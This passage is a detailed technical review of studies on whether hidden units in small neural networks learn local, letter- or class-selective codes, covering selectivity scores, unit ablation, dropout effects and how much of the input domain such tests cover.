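After training, Bowers and colleagues presented all 1,000 words one at a time and recorded the activation of every hidden unit, for a total of 200,000 activations per network. Only the last condition in the table produced clear bands. In that network, unit 18 was close to 1 for words containing "k" and close to 0 for all other words, with a score of 0.73.

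Each letter occurs in exactly 100 of the 1,000 words, so the score for "k" compares the lowest activation among the 100 words with a "k" to the highest among the other 900. Only about 30 of those 100 words were in the training vocabulary. The score therefore also covers words the network was not trained on, about 70 with a "k" and about 630 without one.

For a word at the start of a list, it's possible to work out what a positive score requires. The word turns on three input units, so a hidden unit's sum is one onset weight, one vowel weight and one coda weight, plus a constant. The hardest comparison is between a "k" word with the least favourable vowel and coda and some other word with the most favourable ones. The unit separates the two groups exactly when

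(weight of k) − (largest weight of any other onset) > (spread of the vowel weights) + (spread of the coda weights)

where the spread is the largest weight minus the smallest. All 1,000 responses follow from 30 weights and a constant, much as each weight in Hinton's family-tree network gave the response to one person. This applies at the step when the word comes in. One step later, as the network begins to recall the word, each hidden unit also depends on what the other hidden units were doing, and there is no such shortcut.

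The 1,000 words are all the words the task can present one at a time. But thirty binary inputs allow 2^30 patterns, or about a billion, so only about one pattern in a million is a word.

### What the selective units had in common

In the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary, 33 units scored above 0.1, including four "off" units. Bowers and colleagues say these units covered 23 of the 30 letters, but their list of the units contains only 22 different letters, including all ten vowels and only five of the ten onsets. At a threshold of 0.5, 14 letters had one unit each, and none of these were "off" units.

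The group then repeated all four conditions five times. Again, only lists from the large vocabulary produced selective units, with an average of 23.8 at the lower threshold and 12.4 at the higher one. The standard deviation at the lower threshold was 3.35, so the network they describe in detail, which had 33, had an unusually large number of weakly selective units, though its count at the higher threshold of 0.5 was fairly typical.

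Their explanation is that a network trained on only 30 words can rely on a bias. Those words make 24,360 ordered lists of three different words, and when a merged pattern is ambiguous, the network can favour the familiar list most likely to have produced it. This bias helps with familiar words but works against new ones, which fits the poor recall of untrained words. With 300 words there are nearly 27 million such lists, too many for a bias to resolve, so on this account the network has to learn codes that don't get confused. Letter units also happen to work for new words, because a new word is a new combination of the same letters.

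The single-word results support part of this. A network trained on the same 30 words one at a time recalled 81% of the untrained words, so the small vocabulary can't fully explain the failure with lists.

Longer training was another possible cause of the selective units, because the network with letter units had trained for by far the longest. The group tested this by training networks with fewer and fewer hidden units on single words from the large vocabulary. The network with only ten hidden units needed 10 million trials to get every trained word right, yet none of its units scored above 0.5. Long training on a hard task was therefore not enough to produce selective units.

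The group also used the explanation to predict what they would find inside older networks, which they rebuilt and recorded:

| Rebuilt network | Could it recall new items? | Units above 0.1 | Units above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 hidden units, trained on 999 of 1,000 syllables | yes | 34 | 18 |
| 200 hidden units, trained on 500 of 600 syllables | yes | 24 | 12 |
| Trained on 25 letters, each a random pattern of five active inputs | no | not reported | 0 |

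The predictions were correct, which is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. But these networks differed in more than one way. The two successful networks had separate input units for letters, which would make letter detectors easier to learn, and the third did not. The group did find that another older network, with one input unit for each letter and a small vocabulary, also had no units above 0.5.

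An average word still produced activations above 0.5 in about 14% of the hidden units, or 28 of the 200, compared with 20% in the small-vocabulary network. A pure letter code would need only three active units. Bowers and colleagues use this result against the argument, based on brain recordings, that grandmother cells cannot exist because too many neurons respond to each picture. In their network, a single word turned on many units, and some of those units were still selective for one letter.

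### What happened when the group removed a unit

A unit that responds only to "i" words seems likely to be what the network uses to recall an "i". To test this, Bowers and colleagues removed each of the 33 selective units in turn and tested the damaged network on all 1,000 words, one at a time. Researchers later removed units from image networks too, and usually called this ablation.

For the 29 units that signal by switching on, the prediction was that the network would fail on the 100 words containing the letter and still manage the other 900. The second half was right almost without exception, with 99% or 100% of the other words correct every time. The first half was right only about 25% of the time on average, and the results for individual units ranged from no failures to complete failure:

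| Unit removed | Letter | Selectivity score | Failures on words with that letter | Other "on" unit for the same letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | i | 0.99 | 0% | 152 |
| 56 | x | 0.86 | 0% | none |
| 175 | n | 0.80 | 0% | none |
| 18 | k | 0.73 | 33% | none |
| 157 | z | 0.65 | 0% | none |
| 152 | i | 0.42 | 100% | 155 |
| 183 | f | 0.36 | 81% | none |

Unit 155 was an almost perfect "i" detector, but the network still recalled all 100 "i" words without it. Unit 152 scored less than half as high at detecting "i", but without it the network failed on all of those words.

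The group suggested that redundant units might explain why some removals were harmless. Perhaps the network could do without unit 155 because unit 152 also coded for "i". But the two units were not interchangeable, since unit 155 could not compensate for the loss of unit 152.

Unit 56 is a more direct test because it was the only selective unit for "x". Removing it did no harm. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge this and think the network probably also had a distributed code for "x". Eight of the 29 removals caused no failures, and in four of those eight (the units for "j", "n", "x" and "z") the network had no other selective unit for the letter. Spare selective units can therefore explain at most half of the harmless removals.

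Units with higher scores were not more important either. The 14 units scoring 0.5 or more caused failures on an average of 16% of the words with their letter, while the 15 lower-scoring units averaged 33%. The six highest-scoring units averaged under 3%. Twenty-nine units from one network are too few to show that selective units matter less in general, but anyone choosing units by their selectivity score would have picked some of the least important ones.

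A unit's activation depends on its incoming connections, while the effect of removing it depends on its outgoing connections and on what the other 199 units can do without it. If all of a unit's outgoing weights were zero, it could respond perfectly to "i" and have no influence on the answer. Recording its activation on more words would not show this. The group knew exactly how each unit responded to every word in the task, but still had to remove the units to find out which ones the network depended on.

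Martin reads the 25% average as a sign that the selective units were parts of distributed codes, because damage to a distributed code usually causes a partial loss. Bowers and colleagues emphasise that the damage was specific, since the network hardly ever failed on words without the letter. They add that no serious grandmother cell theory predicts that losing one neuron would mean losing a word, because brains would have many copies. The results for I-words fit Bowers and colleagues' reading when unit 152 is removed and Martin's when unit 155 is removed, so probably neither reading fits all 29 units.

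The four "off" units are harder to interpret. Unit 122 was less active for words with an "o", and when it was removed, the network still recalled all of those words but failed on every other word. Removing unit 92, which was less active for words with a "v", made the network fail on 97% of the words without a "v". Removing either of the other two units had little effect. The group concluded that such units stand for "anything but" their letter and are probably not local codes.

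There is another explanation for units 122 and 92. Removing a unit affects the rest of the network in the same way as holding its activation at zero. If low activation is the signal for "o", the damaged network receives that signal all the time, so it would get the "o" words right and put an "o" into everything else. Checking whether most of the wrong answers contained an "o" would show whether unit 122 was signalling "o" by switching off.

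### Single words and lists

Martin points out that the group trained its networks on lists but recorded the hidden units only on single words. These recordings would miss a unit that detects "n" in the first word but does something else by the fourth.

Testing every list is impractical because nine different words from the 300-word vocabulary can form about 1.7 × 10^22 lists. At a million lists per second, presenting them all would take some 550 million years. If the 15 million training trials were spread evenly over the nine list lengths, training included fewer than two million nine-word lists.

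The results of the single-word test partly apply to lists. The earlier words in a list add an amount to each hidden unit's sum, and that amount is the same whichever of the 1,000 possible words comes next. If a unit's sum is higher for every "k" word than for any other word in the single-word test, it will therefore still be higher when the words follow the same beginning, although the sigmoid may make the difference in activation too small to see easily. When two lists begin differently, however, a word without a "k" in one might produce a higher activation than a "k" word in the other, and then the activation alone no longer shows whether the current word has a "k".

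In similar networks, hidden units often seem to be selective for a word at the first position in a list but not at every position. Martin trained networks on the 2014 task and recorded them at every position, using a sample of lists in which each word followed different words. In one experiment with a 30-word vocabulary and lists of three, about 38 units per network were selective for a word at the first position, at a threshold of 0.1, but only about 18 were selective for the same word at all three positions. With lists of seven, about 39 were selective at the first position and about 13 at all seven.

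One of the older networks that the group rebuilt, which had 75 hidden units, trained on lists of no more than three syllables. The group could have tested this network on every possible list, since there are about a billion and a computer testing a million per second would finish in 17 minutes. The 1,000 single syllables make up about a millionth of these lists.

Martin also failed to reproduce the main 2014 finding. No trained network had a unit above 0.5, longer lists did not produce more selective units, and the larger vocabulary produced fewer of them. The failure is not conclusive, because networks with the original training method and starting state did not learn the task, so Martin had to change both. Something about the original software may have mattered.

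Another of Martin's experiments more seriously challenges the claim that networks need local codes to hold several words. It used long short-term memory units, a type of recurrent unit with gates that control what it stores and forgets. These networks got 98% of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary right, compared with 20% for the 2014 networks, and had no units selective for words or letters. However, Martin recorded only the units' outputs, not their internal memory, which could have contained selective codes.

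Selective units can also arise by chance. Before any training, a unit in one of Martin's networks scored 0.498 for a single word, just below the threshold for a local code. But that unit only had to respond more to one word than to the other 29. The letter units of 2015 had to separate 100 words from 900, which is far less likely by chance. Martin's untrained networks with 300 words had almost no letter units. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 2015 units, but whether the superposition catastrophe caused them remains in doubt.

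### Random patterns and photographs of faces

Berkeley's logic network developed selective units even though it never represented two problems at once, so superposition could not be the only cause. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) examined another possible cause, the arbitrariness of the task. In an arbitrary task, similar inputs can have quite different answers. A distributed code makes such a task harder because it gives similar inputs similar patterns, whereas a local code would keep them apart.

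They trained feed-forward networks, which have no memory of earlier inputs, to link random patterns of 500 binary digits to random patterns of 50 binary digits. They varied the share of active inputs from 20% to 80%, the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, and the size of the hidden layer. The paper gives the hidden-layer sizes as 100, 500 and 1,000 in some places and 100, 200 and 400 in another. They trained ten networks in each of the 36 conditions. They looked for units that separated one input from all the others and found none at a threshold of 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3.

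In this experiment, "every input" means every pattern in the training set, and the test covered them all. The pairs are random and follow no rule, so patterns outside the training set have no correct answer.

In the next experiment, Vankov and Bowers used 50 groups of ten patterns, with a different answer for each group, as when a network learns to give the same name to many pictures of one person. They varied how similar the patterns within a group were, and how similar the groups were to each other. Again they found no local codes at any of the three thresholds.

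Then they replaced the random patterns with 400 photographs of faces, ten for each of 40 people. Each photograph was 45 by 37 grey dots, giving 1,665 inputs, each with a value from 0 to 1. The networks learned no local codes when every photograph had its own answer, but they learned local codes for an average of six people when all ten photographs of a person shared one answer. (The paper gives this as six out of 20, although the experiment used 40.) Unit 312 responded only to photographs of the ninth person. In one network with 500 hidden units, Bowers counted 16 that were selective for a person.

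Difficulty doesn't explain this result either, since the version without local codes took nearly six times as much training. Random patterns that shared an answer were not enough to produce local codes, and neither were photographs that each had their own answer. Vankov and Bowers say they have no good intuition about why combining photographs with shared answers worked.

They were also puzzled by Berkeley's logic network, which learned selective units from binary inputs. One difference they don't discuss is that Berkeley's network used value units as hidden units, while theirs used sigmoids. Bowers notes elsewhere that Berkeley's group had found no local codes with sigmoids. This difference could explain the result for the logic network, but not for the faces, where the hidden units were also sigmoids.

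The test for faces was also weaker than the one for words. The score for unit 312 compares ten photographs of one person with 390 of other people. These 400 photographs are the complete dataset, but they don't cover every possible input, because anyone could photograph the same 40 people again in different light or from another side. Bowers left open whether the important factor was the shared answers or something about the images.

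## 2018: the artificial codeword task and its selective units

The 2017 experiments did not explain why photographs that shared an answer produced local codes but random patterns that shared an answer did not. Photographs are poorly suited to answering this because nobody can say exactly what ten pictures of the same face have in common. Gale and colleagues therefore generated their own inputs, so they could set in advance how much the members of a class shared. They varied the inputs, the outputs and the network, and counted the local codes each time. They chose pattern classification over image recognition because it let them test a network "with all possible patterns".

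### Building the codewords

The paper explains the recipe with a small example that has 12 binary digits and three classes. Each class starts from a prototype, which has a block of four ones in its own position and zeros everywhere else:

| Class | Prototype |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 0000 0000 |
| 2 | 0000 1111 0000 |
| 3 | 0000 0000 1111 |

The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance. Any two of these prototypes are a distance of 8 apart.

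The dataset does not include the prototypes. To make a member of class 2, the program keeps the prototype's block of four ones and fills the other eight positions with random digits, exactly two of which are ones. For example, the random digits 0100 0010 give the codeword 0100 1111 0010. A second draw of 1000 0001 gives 1000 1111 0001, which is a distance of 4 from the first codeword. The class 1 codeword 1111 0001 1000 is a distance of 8 from the first codeword.

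An optional last step, perturbation, changes some of the ones in the block to zeros, with a new random choice for each codeword. At a rate of one quarter, one of the four ones becomes a zero, so the first codeword might become 0100 1101 0010.

Without perturbation, these rules allow 28 codewords in each class, for a total of 84 of the 4,096 possible patterns.

The codewords used in the experiments had 500 digits and were divided into ten classes, so each class had its own block of 50 digits that were ones in all its codewords. In the standard dataset, a third of the remaining 450 digits were also ones, for a total of 200 ones per codeword. The researchers generated 500 codewords, 50 for each class.

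No single input identifies a class, because an input in a class's block is on for all 50 members but also for about 150 of the other 450 codewords. A hidden unit could detect a class simply by adding up the 50 inputs in that class's block. The total would be 50 for every member and about 17 for a typical non-member, with few non-members above 26. A local code was therefore possible for every class, and the experiment tested whether training would produce one.

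The 500 codewords are "all possible patterns" only in the sense that they make up the whole dataset. The same recipe could produce about 10^123 codewords for each class. About one in 5 × 10^25 of these would also contain another class's complete block, so it could have come from either class. A hidden unit has the same activation for such a codeword whichever class it came from, so no unit could separate the classes perfectly over every codeword the recipe allows. Perfect separation is possible only on a smaller set, such as the 500 codewords the group used.

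### The networks and the counting rule

Each network had 500 inputs, one layer of sigmoid hidden units and, in the standard version, 50 outputs. The correct output for each class had 25 of the 50 units on, so the outputs formed a distributed code. Gale and colleagues trained every network for 45,000 epochs, or complete passes through the data, and all reached 100% accuracy. An output counted as on above 0.9 and off below 0.1. Each point on their graphs averages at least ten networks.

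They counted a hidden unit as a local code if its selectivity score was above 0.05, a tenth of the threshold Bowers and colleagues used in 2014. Most of the units they counted scored higher than 0.05, but the two they used as examples scored only about +0.12 and −0.2.

Read literally, the paper's formula for the score can't produce that −0.2, because for an "off" unit the smaller of its two differences is the full range of the unit's activations, with a minus sign. Three invented units show the problem:

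| Unit | Activations inside A | Activations outside A | Min[A] − Max[not-A] | Max[A] − Min[not-A] | Printed formula | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.50 | +0.12 | +0.80 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Off | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| Overlapping | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.90 | −0.60 | +0.50 | −0.60 | 0 |

Using whichever difference is smaller in absolute size gives the right score for the second row but the wrong one for the third, where a unit that separates nothing would score +0.50. The score therefore needs two cases. It is Min[A] − Max[not-A] when every activation inside A is higher than all those outside it, and Max[A] − Min[not-A] when every activation inside A is lower. Martin, one of the paper's three authors, later defined the score this way and gave overlapping units a zero. The 2018 paper does not specify whether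 the counts include "off" units, whose negative scores can be "above 0.05" only if the sign is ignored.

The threshold also explains an apparent contradiction in the paper. Gale and colleagues write that scores kept rising during training while the number of selective units stopped changing once a network reached 100% accuracy, but they also write that longer training produces more local codes. Both can be true if the first statement is about units with any gap and the second is about units with a gap wider than 0.05. The group thought the most likely reason for the increase in local codes was that weakly selective units were crossing the threshold.

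### The number of local codes and the size of the layer

Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units were local codes. For the standard dataset, networks with 1,000 hidden units had the most local codes, and networks with 500 had the highest percentage. Both had about 20, or roughly two per class.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain. Curves that the group fitted for a later experiment start at 20.6 local codes for 500 hidden units and 19.7 for 1,000, which reverses the order of the two sizes. The number of local codes varied between networks with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so an average over ten networks has a standard error of about 1.4, which is more than the difference between the two sizes.

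Gale and colleagues attribute the peak to the network's capacity. They suggest that local codes are harder to learn but use the available units more efficiently, and that a very large layer has enough spare capacity to do without them. The decline in large layers fits this account, but the group did not measure efficiency or learning effort. The threshold could also be responsible for the decline. A larger layer divides the work among more units, so each unit may respond less strongly, and a selective unit whose gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.04 is no longer counted. Recounting the units at several thresholds would show how much of the decline comes from this effect.

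To rule out coincidence, the group calculated how likely a unit was to separate a class by chance. If a unit ranked the 500 codewords in random order, the probability that the 50 members of a given class would take the top 50 places is 1/C(500, 50), or about 4.3 × 10^−70, where C(500, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 codewords from 500. The paper gives 4.32 × 10^−71, which is ten times too small, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

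The assumption of random order is a bigger weakness, because all the members of a class share 50 inputs, and even an untrained unit's random weights move them up or down together. By a rough estimate, this shift would have to be about ten times its typical size to separate a class completely, so untrained units should still almost never separate one. Recording untrained networks would test this directly. In 2017, Vankov and Bowers did this for their random-pattern networks and found no selective units before training, even at a threshold of 0.1.

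### Fewer inputs and sparser inputs

Networks trained on fewer codewords per class learned more local codes. Gale and colleagues suggest that learning a short-cut for each class is more efficient when there are fewer examples. Their recipe guarantees that such a short-cut exists.

But the way they measured selectivity would produce some of this difference even if training had no effect. To count as selective, a unit in a network trained on 500 codewords has to separate 50 members of a class from 450 others. With 1,000 codewords, it has to separate 100 from 900, and adding codewords can never widen the gap between them. The group could have distinguished the two explanations by recording the hidden units of the networks trained on fewer codewords while presenting new codewords generated the same way. If the extra local codes remained, that would mean the smaller training set had encouraged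 them.

The group also changed how many of the 450 random digits were ones. The average Hamming distances in this table follow from the recipe:

| Ones among the random digits | Share of a codeword's ones that are in its class block | Average distance within a class | Average distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | one half | 89 | 168 |
| 100 | one third | 156 | 216 |
| 150 (standard) | one quarter | 200 | 244 |

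The sparsest inputs, in the top row, produced far more local codes than the other two datasets, and the peak moved to networks with 2,000 hidden units. Gale and colleagues conclude that the larger the block's share of the codeword, the stronger the pressure to learn a local code. They also noticed that with the sparsest inputs, any two members of the same class were closer together than any two members of different classes, while in the other two datasets the within-class and between-class distances overlapped. This could explain why the number of local codes jumped instead of rising steadily. But there are only three datasets, and the block's share and the separation between classes rise together across them, so the results can't show which of the two matters.

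### Damaging the shared block

The perturbation experiment is the paper's most direct test of an explanation, because it weakens what the members of a class share and leaves the random digits alone. The number of local codes fell quickly at first and then more slowly. If P is the fraction of the block switched to zero, the fitted curves are:

500 hidden units: number of local codes = 20.62 − 30.65 × √P

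1,000 hidden units: number of local codes = 19.72 − 32.29 × √P

Switching off 10% of the block, or five of its 50 digits, removes about half of the local codes. The two curves reach zero when about 45% and 37% of the block is switched off, and the group puts the disappearance of local codes at about 40%. At that point, 60% of the digits in the block are still ones, compared with a third of the digits elsewhere.

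Gale and colleagues conclude that local codes appear only when the members of a class have invariant features in common. The experiment supports a looser claim, that the members must resemble one another but don't need to have any particular digit in common. When perturbation switches off a random tenth of the block in each codeword, a given digit in the block has only a 0.5% chance of staying on in all 50 members of the class. On average, about 0.25 digits per block stay on in every member, so most classes have none in their block. The curves still show about ten local codes per network.

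The disappearance of local codes at 40% is also surprising, because a selective unit was still possible for nearly every class, yet the networks solved the task without learning one. A unit that added up the 50 inputs in a block would get a total of 30 for every member of the class. The highest total among the 450 other codewords would usually be about 26, and the chance that any of them reached 30 is roughly 1%. However, the gap between the class's total and the highest other total had shrunk from about 24 inputs to about four, which would make a score above 0.05 harder to reach.

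### Changing the output code and the type of unit

Image classifiers normally use one-hot coding, in which each class has its own output unit. This is a local code at the output. Gale and colleagues avoided it in their standard networks because they worried that it would encourage local codes in the hidden layer. When they tried it, very few appeared there.

The group suggests that a network benefits from having a few local codes somewhere, so it learns them if the outputs don't already provide them. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause. The one-hot version had ten outputs instead of 50, and only one of them was on for each class instead of 25. Either change could affect what the hidden units learn. A network with 50 outputs, five for each class, would keep the number of outputs the same while still giving each class its own. The group used this result to make predictions about deep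 image networks and later tested those predictions on photographs.

They also replaced the sigmoids with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when the weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. These networks generally had a few more local codes, and the number peaked at a smaller layer size. The group attributes this to ReLUs learning faster, so that more units had passed the threshold by the end of the 45,000 epochs.

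A sigmoid's activation can't exceed 1, but a ReLU's has no upper limit, so a gap of 0.05 may be a much smaller part of the ReLU's range. The paper describes no adjustment for this. In later work, Martin rescaled each ReLU's activations to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which makes the two types easier to compare. Without such a correction, the small increase in the 2018 networks is weak evidence that ReLUs favour local codes.

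### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of hidden units at each step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. It had the largest effect for which the paper gives exact figures. Gale and colleagues trained between 220 and 310 networks at each level:

| Hidden units dropped during training | Networks | Fewest local codes | Mean | Most local codes | Standard deviation |
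|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 8 | 18.44 | 34 | 4.55 |
| 20% | 310 | 4 | 16.13 | 29 | 4.19 |
| 50% | 260 | 7 | 20.65 | 41 | 4.96 |
| 70% | 250 | 15 | 34.54 | 57 | 8.05 |
| 90% | 250 | 0 | 73.80 | 125 | 24.53 |

The mean number of local codes at 90% dropout is four times the mean without dropout, but the mean at 20% is lower than at 0%. With this many networks, that drop of 2.3 is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The group notes that people generally use dropout of 20% to 50%. Within that range, the number of local codes stayed within about 13% of its value without dropout. The large increase came only at higher levels, which people rarely use because they slow training so much.

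The group argues that networks develop local codes because these protect against noise. If dropout removes 20% of the units, a fully distributed code loses 20% of its information every time, while a code that uses a single unit loses nothing 80% of the time and everything the other 20%. Extra units for the same class reduce the risk of a total loss, and with 74 local codes for ten classes, many must have been duplicates.

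Duplicate local codes alone would not have been enough for the networks to learn the task at 90% dropout. If dropout removes a fraction d of the units, the chance of losing all k local codes for a class is d^k. The average network at 90% dropout had about seven local codes per class, and 0.9^7 is 48%. Even if the local codes were spread evenly over the classes, a class would lose all of them in nearly half of the training steps. Getting that risk below 5% would take 29 local codes per class. Since the networks did learn the task, the other hidden units must have carried much of the information.

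At least one of the networks trained with 90% dropout had no local codes and still classified every codeword correctly, so local codes were not necessary for learning the task, even with heavy noise. They could still have made the trained networks more robust, but the group didn't test this by removing units. The 250 networks trained with 90% dropout would have suited this test because they had between 0 and 125 local codes each. If local codes do add robustness, the networks with more of them should make fewer errors when someone switches off hidden units at random after training.

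### Why the 2017 networks had no local codes

Vankov and Bowers had found no local codes for groups of artificial patterns in networks of much the same design. Two differences stand out. Their groups had no exactly shared block, and they looked only for units scoring above 0.3. There were other differences too:

| | Grouped patterns, 2017 | Standard codewords, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | −1 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
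| Classes and members | 50 classes of 10 | 10 classes of 50 |
| Block of digits identical in all members | none | 50 digits |
| Training | about 8,000 to 15,000 trials on average | 45,000 epochs |
| Lowest threshold | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Weak resemblance within the groups can't explain why the 2017 networks had no local codes, because the members of some 2017 groups were more alike than the members of the 2018 classes. Two codewords from the same 2018 class agree on 60% of their digits on average, compared with 51% for two from different classes. In the 2017 condition with the most similar members, two patterns from the same group agreed on roughly 80% to 90% of their digits, depending on whether the reported similarity of 0.8 is between members or between each member and its prototype.

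Martin repeated the grouped-pattern experiment with ten classes of 50 and one-hot outputs, using a measure that gives partial scores to units that don't completely separate a class. It takes the best threshold for each unit and subtracts the share of other inputs above that threshold from the share of class members above it. The average was 0.81 when class members closely resembled one another and differed from other classes, and between 0.58 and 0.65 when they resembled their own class no more than the others. The similarity of the patterns therefore affected selectivity, and Martin argues that the 2017 study missed this effect because it reported only units above 0.3.

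Another of Martin's experiments used classes that varied in how much their members differed from a prototype. In one small network with ten ReLUs, three units each separated a class completely, with scores of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.15. All three would count as local codes under the 2018 rule but not under the 2017 rule. Martin had made each member of the 0.06 unit's class by changing a random 320 of the prototype's 500 digits, so it is extremely unlikely that any digit was the same in all 50 members. A unit can therefore pass the 2018 threshold without its class members sharing an exact block of digits.

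A shared block helps selective units form. In images of handwritten digits, Martin set four pixels at the top edge to the same value in every image of a class, using a different position for each class. Of 30,231 hidden units, 12 separated a class completely, and in all 12 cases that class had the added pixels. But the highest score was 0.19, so a researcher using a threshold of 0.3 would have reported no local codes.

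The lower threshold is therefore the best-supported explanation for the difference between the 2017 and 2018 results, and the shared block probably increased the number of units that exceeded it. Longer training may also have contributed, since scores rise with training. Even if each 2017 trial was a full pass through the data, the 2018 networks trained at least about three times as long. Counting the 2017 units above 0.05 and the 2018 units above 0.3 would show how much of the difference comes from the threshold, but neither paper reports those counts.

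## Which inputs count as all of them

Gale and colleagues decided whether a hidden unit was a local code by comparing its activations on 500 codewords. Another researcher might test the same networks on new codewords, or on every pattern of 500 digits, and get a different count of local codes. Gale and colleagues left experimenters and reviewers to decide which data a network can reasonably be expected to tell apart. They accept training, test and verification data, and even "other data of a similar form", such as different photographs of the same class.

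### What each kind of data adds

Recording a unit on every training input shows with certainty whether it separates the training inputs in the category from the rest. This is much weaker evidence about how the unit treats other inputs, because a unit can separate the training inputs by memorising them.

In the codeword task, a single hidden unit has 500 weights, and there are 500 codewords. Setting a target weighted sum for each codeword gives 500 equations with 500 unknowns, which almost certainly have a solution if the codewords are randomly generated. Some set of weights would therefore separate any 50 codewords from the other 450, even 50 chosen at random from all ten classes. The 2018 units probably did not work this way, because they disappeared when the group weakened the resemblance within each class. But a unit could rely partly on its class's block and partly on chance features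 of these 500 codewords, and scores on the training data would not reveal this.

Test data are inputs that researchers hold back from training, so a unit can't have memorised them. The 3/n rule also applies to them, as long as the researcher fixes the threshold beforehand. It doesn't apply to training inputs, because the learning procedure has already fitted the unit to them.

"Verification data" in the paper is presumably what most researchers call validation data, the held-out inputs they use to choose settings or decide when to stop training. These inputs add more unseen cases, but they are slightly less independent than test data because the researchers kept whichever network did well on them.

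All three usually come from one source and share its peculiarities. New data of a similar form can come from a different source, so they offer the best chance of catching a flaw that all three share. But new data have no natural limit, because someone can always take another photograph.

### Blue sky and tanks

Gale and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that learns "blue sky implies tanks". They remark that telling a sky unit from a tank unit would then take careful thought about which data to test. Suppose every photograph of a tank has a blue sky and every other photograph has a grey one:

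| | Tank | No tank |
|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | in the dataset | missing |
| Grey sky | missing | in the dataset |

Suppose a sky unit has an activation of 0.9 for blue skies and 0.1 for grey ones. Its selectivity score for tanks on this dataset is +0.8, the same as that of a real tank detector with the same two activations. Recording the activations for every photograph ten times would not distinguish the two units. Adding one photograph of a tank under a grey sky lowers the sky unit's score to zero, and also adding one of an empty field under a blue sky lowers it to −0.8.

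Either kind of missing photograph is enough to tell a sky unit from a tank unit, but there are other possibilities. A unit might need both a tank and a blue sky, or respond to either. A researcher needs both kinds of photograph to tell all four apart:

| What the unit detects | Tank, grey sky | No tank, blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | on | off |
| Blue sky | off | on |
| Tank and blue sky together | off | off |
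| Tank or blue sky | on | on |

The example comes from a well-known but probably untrue story about an army network. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects conflicting versions from several decades and traces the story to a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. In a version that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, the researchers take 200 photographs and train the network on half of them. The network classifies the other 100 correctly but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests, because in both halves the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days.

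In this version of the story, which may be fictional, testing the network on the 100 held-back photographs would reveal memorising but not reliance on the weather, because those photographs have the same skies as the others. By the 3/n rule, 100 correct answers would show that the network fails on at most about 3% of photographs from that source, but would set no limit on its failure rate for photographs from another source.

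Gale and colleagues chose the other digits in their codewords at random, so no unwanted feature reliably accompanies a class. But they describe no held-out codewords, so their data offer less protection against memorising.

### Why adding inputs never raises the score

The sky unit's score fell with each kind of photograph added, and no photograph could have raised it. If the weights and category membership stay fixed, a new input can only lower the lowest activation inside the category, raise the highest activation outside it, or change neither. The same is true of a unit that signals by switching off, with "inside" and "outside" exchanged.

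A score measured on one set is therefore an upper bound on the score for any larger set that contains it. Adding inputs can close a gap but cannot remove an overlap. A reported selectivity of 0.12 is incomplete without the inputs it was measured on, such as a particular set of 500 codewords, and scores from test sets of very different sizes are hard to compare.

Rescaling activations, as Martin did with ReLUs, complicates this argument. New inputs can widen a unit's range, which shrinks its rescaled score towards zero. A positive score still can't rise, but an overlapping unit's score can become less negative, though never positive.

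The argument also does not cover retraining. A network trained on more inputs has different weights, and its units may score higher or lower than before.

### Five hundred codewords out of 10^124

The "all possible patterns" that Gale and colleagues tested were only the 500 codewords in their dataset. In the standard condition, the number of possible codewords for each class is the number of ways to place 150 ones among the 450 digits outside its block:

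C(450, 150) = 450! / (150! × 300!) ≈ 10^123

With ten classes, the rules allow about 10^124 codewords. Presenting them all at a million per second would take about 3 × 10^110 years. Even so, only about one in 3 × 10^26 of the possible 500-digit inputs is a codeword.

The test therefore left out nearly all of the task domain, whereas the word study of 2015 covered every single word its rules allowed.

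The 500 codewords are not all the valid inputs for this task, because a new codeword with the class 1 block would also belong to class 1. It would be the equivalent of a different photograph of the same thing, which the paper counts as reasonable data. A fixed list can cover every valid input when the task is only to classify the items on it, as with the random pairs Vankov and Bowers used in 2017, where a new pattern has no correct answer.

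The paper reports no scores for newly generated codewords. Testing some would have taken little effort, since the program that made the first 500 could have made another million. If a million new codewords from outside a class had all scored below a threshold fixed in advance, we could say with 95% confidence that at most about three in a million such codewords would cross it. A second sample, of new class members, would check the other side of the gap between members' and non-members' scores.

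### Testing every codeword by sorting the weights

For these networks, a researcher can find the exact extremes over all 10^124 codewords without presenting any of them, because there is only one hidden layer and each of its units receives its input directly from the codeword.

For a given class, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Add up the 50 weights on the class's own block. Every member has all of these digits on.
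2. Sort the other 450 weights.
3. Add the 150 smallest to the block total to get the lowest sum any member can have.
4. Add the 150 largest instead to get the highest.

No codeword's sum falls outside these extremes. If a codeword used a different set of 150 digits, swapping one of its weights for a smaller unused one would lower the sum or leave it unchanged, and repeated swaps would end at the 150 smallest. The bias shifts every sum equally and the sigmoid rises with the sum, so the codeword with the lowest sum also has the lowest activation. Ten short sorts, one for each class, cover the whole task domain in a fraction of a second.

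The inequality for the 2015 word networks was a simpler case of the same idea, with one onset, one vowel and one coda to choose. Perturbed codewords need only a small change. If perturbation switches off five digits of the block, the lowest sum uses the 45 smallest weights instead of all 50. The bell-shaped value units in Berkeley's logic network would need more work, because their highest activation may come from a sum in the middle of the range.

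The 12-digit version of the task, where each codeword has a block of four ones and two random ones elsewhere, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a unit that looks like a class 1 detector has these weights:

1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | −1, −1.5, 0, 0

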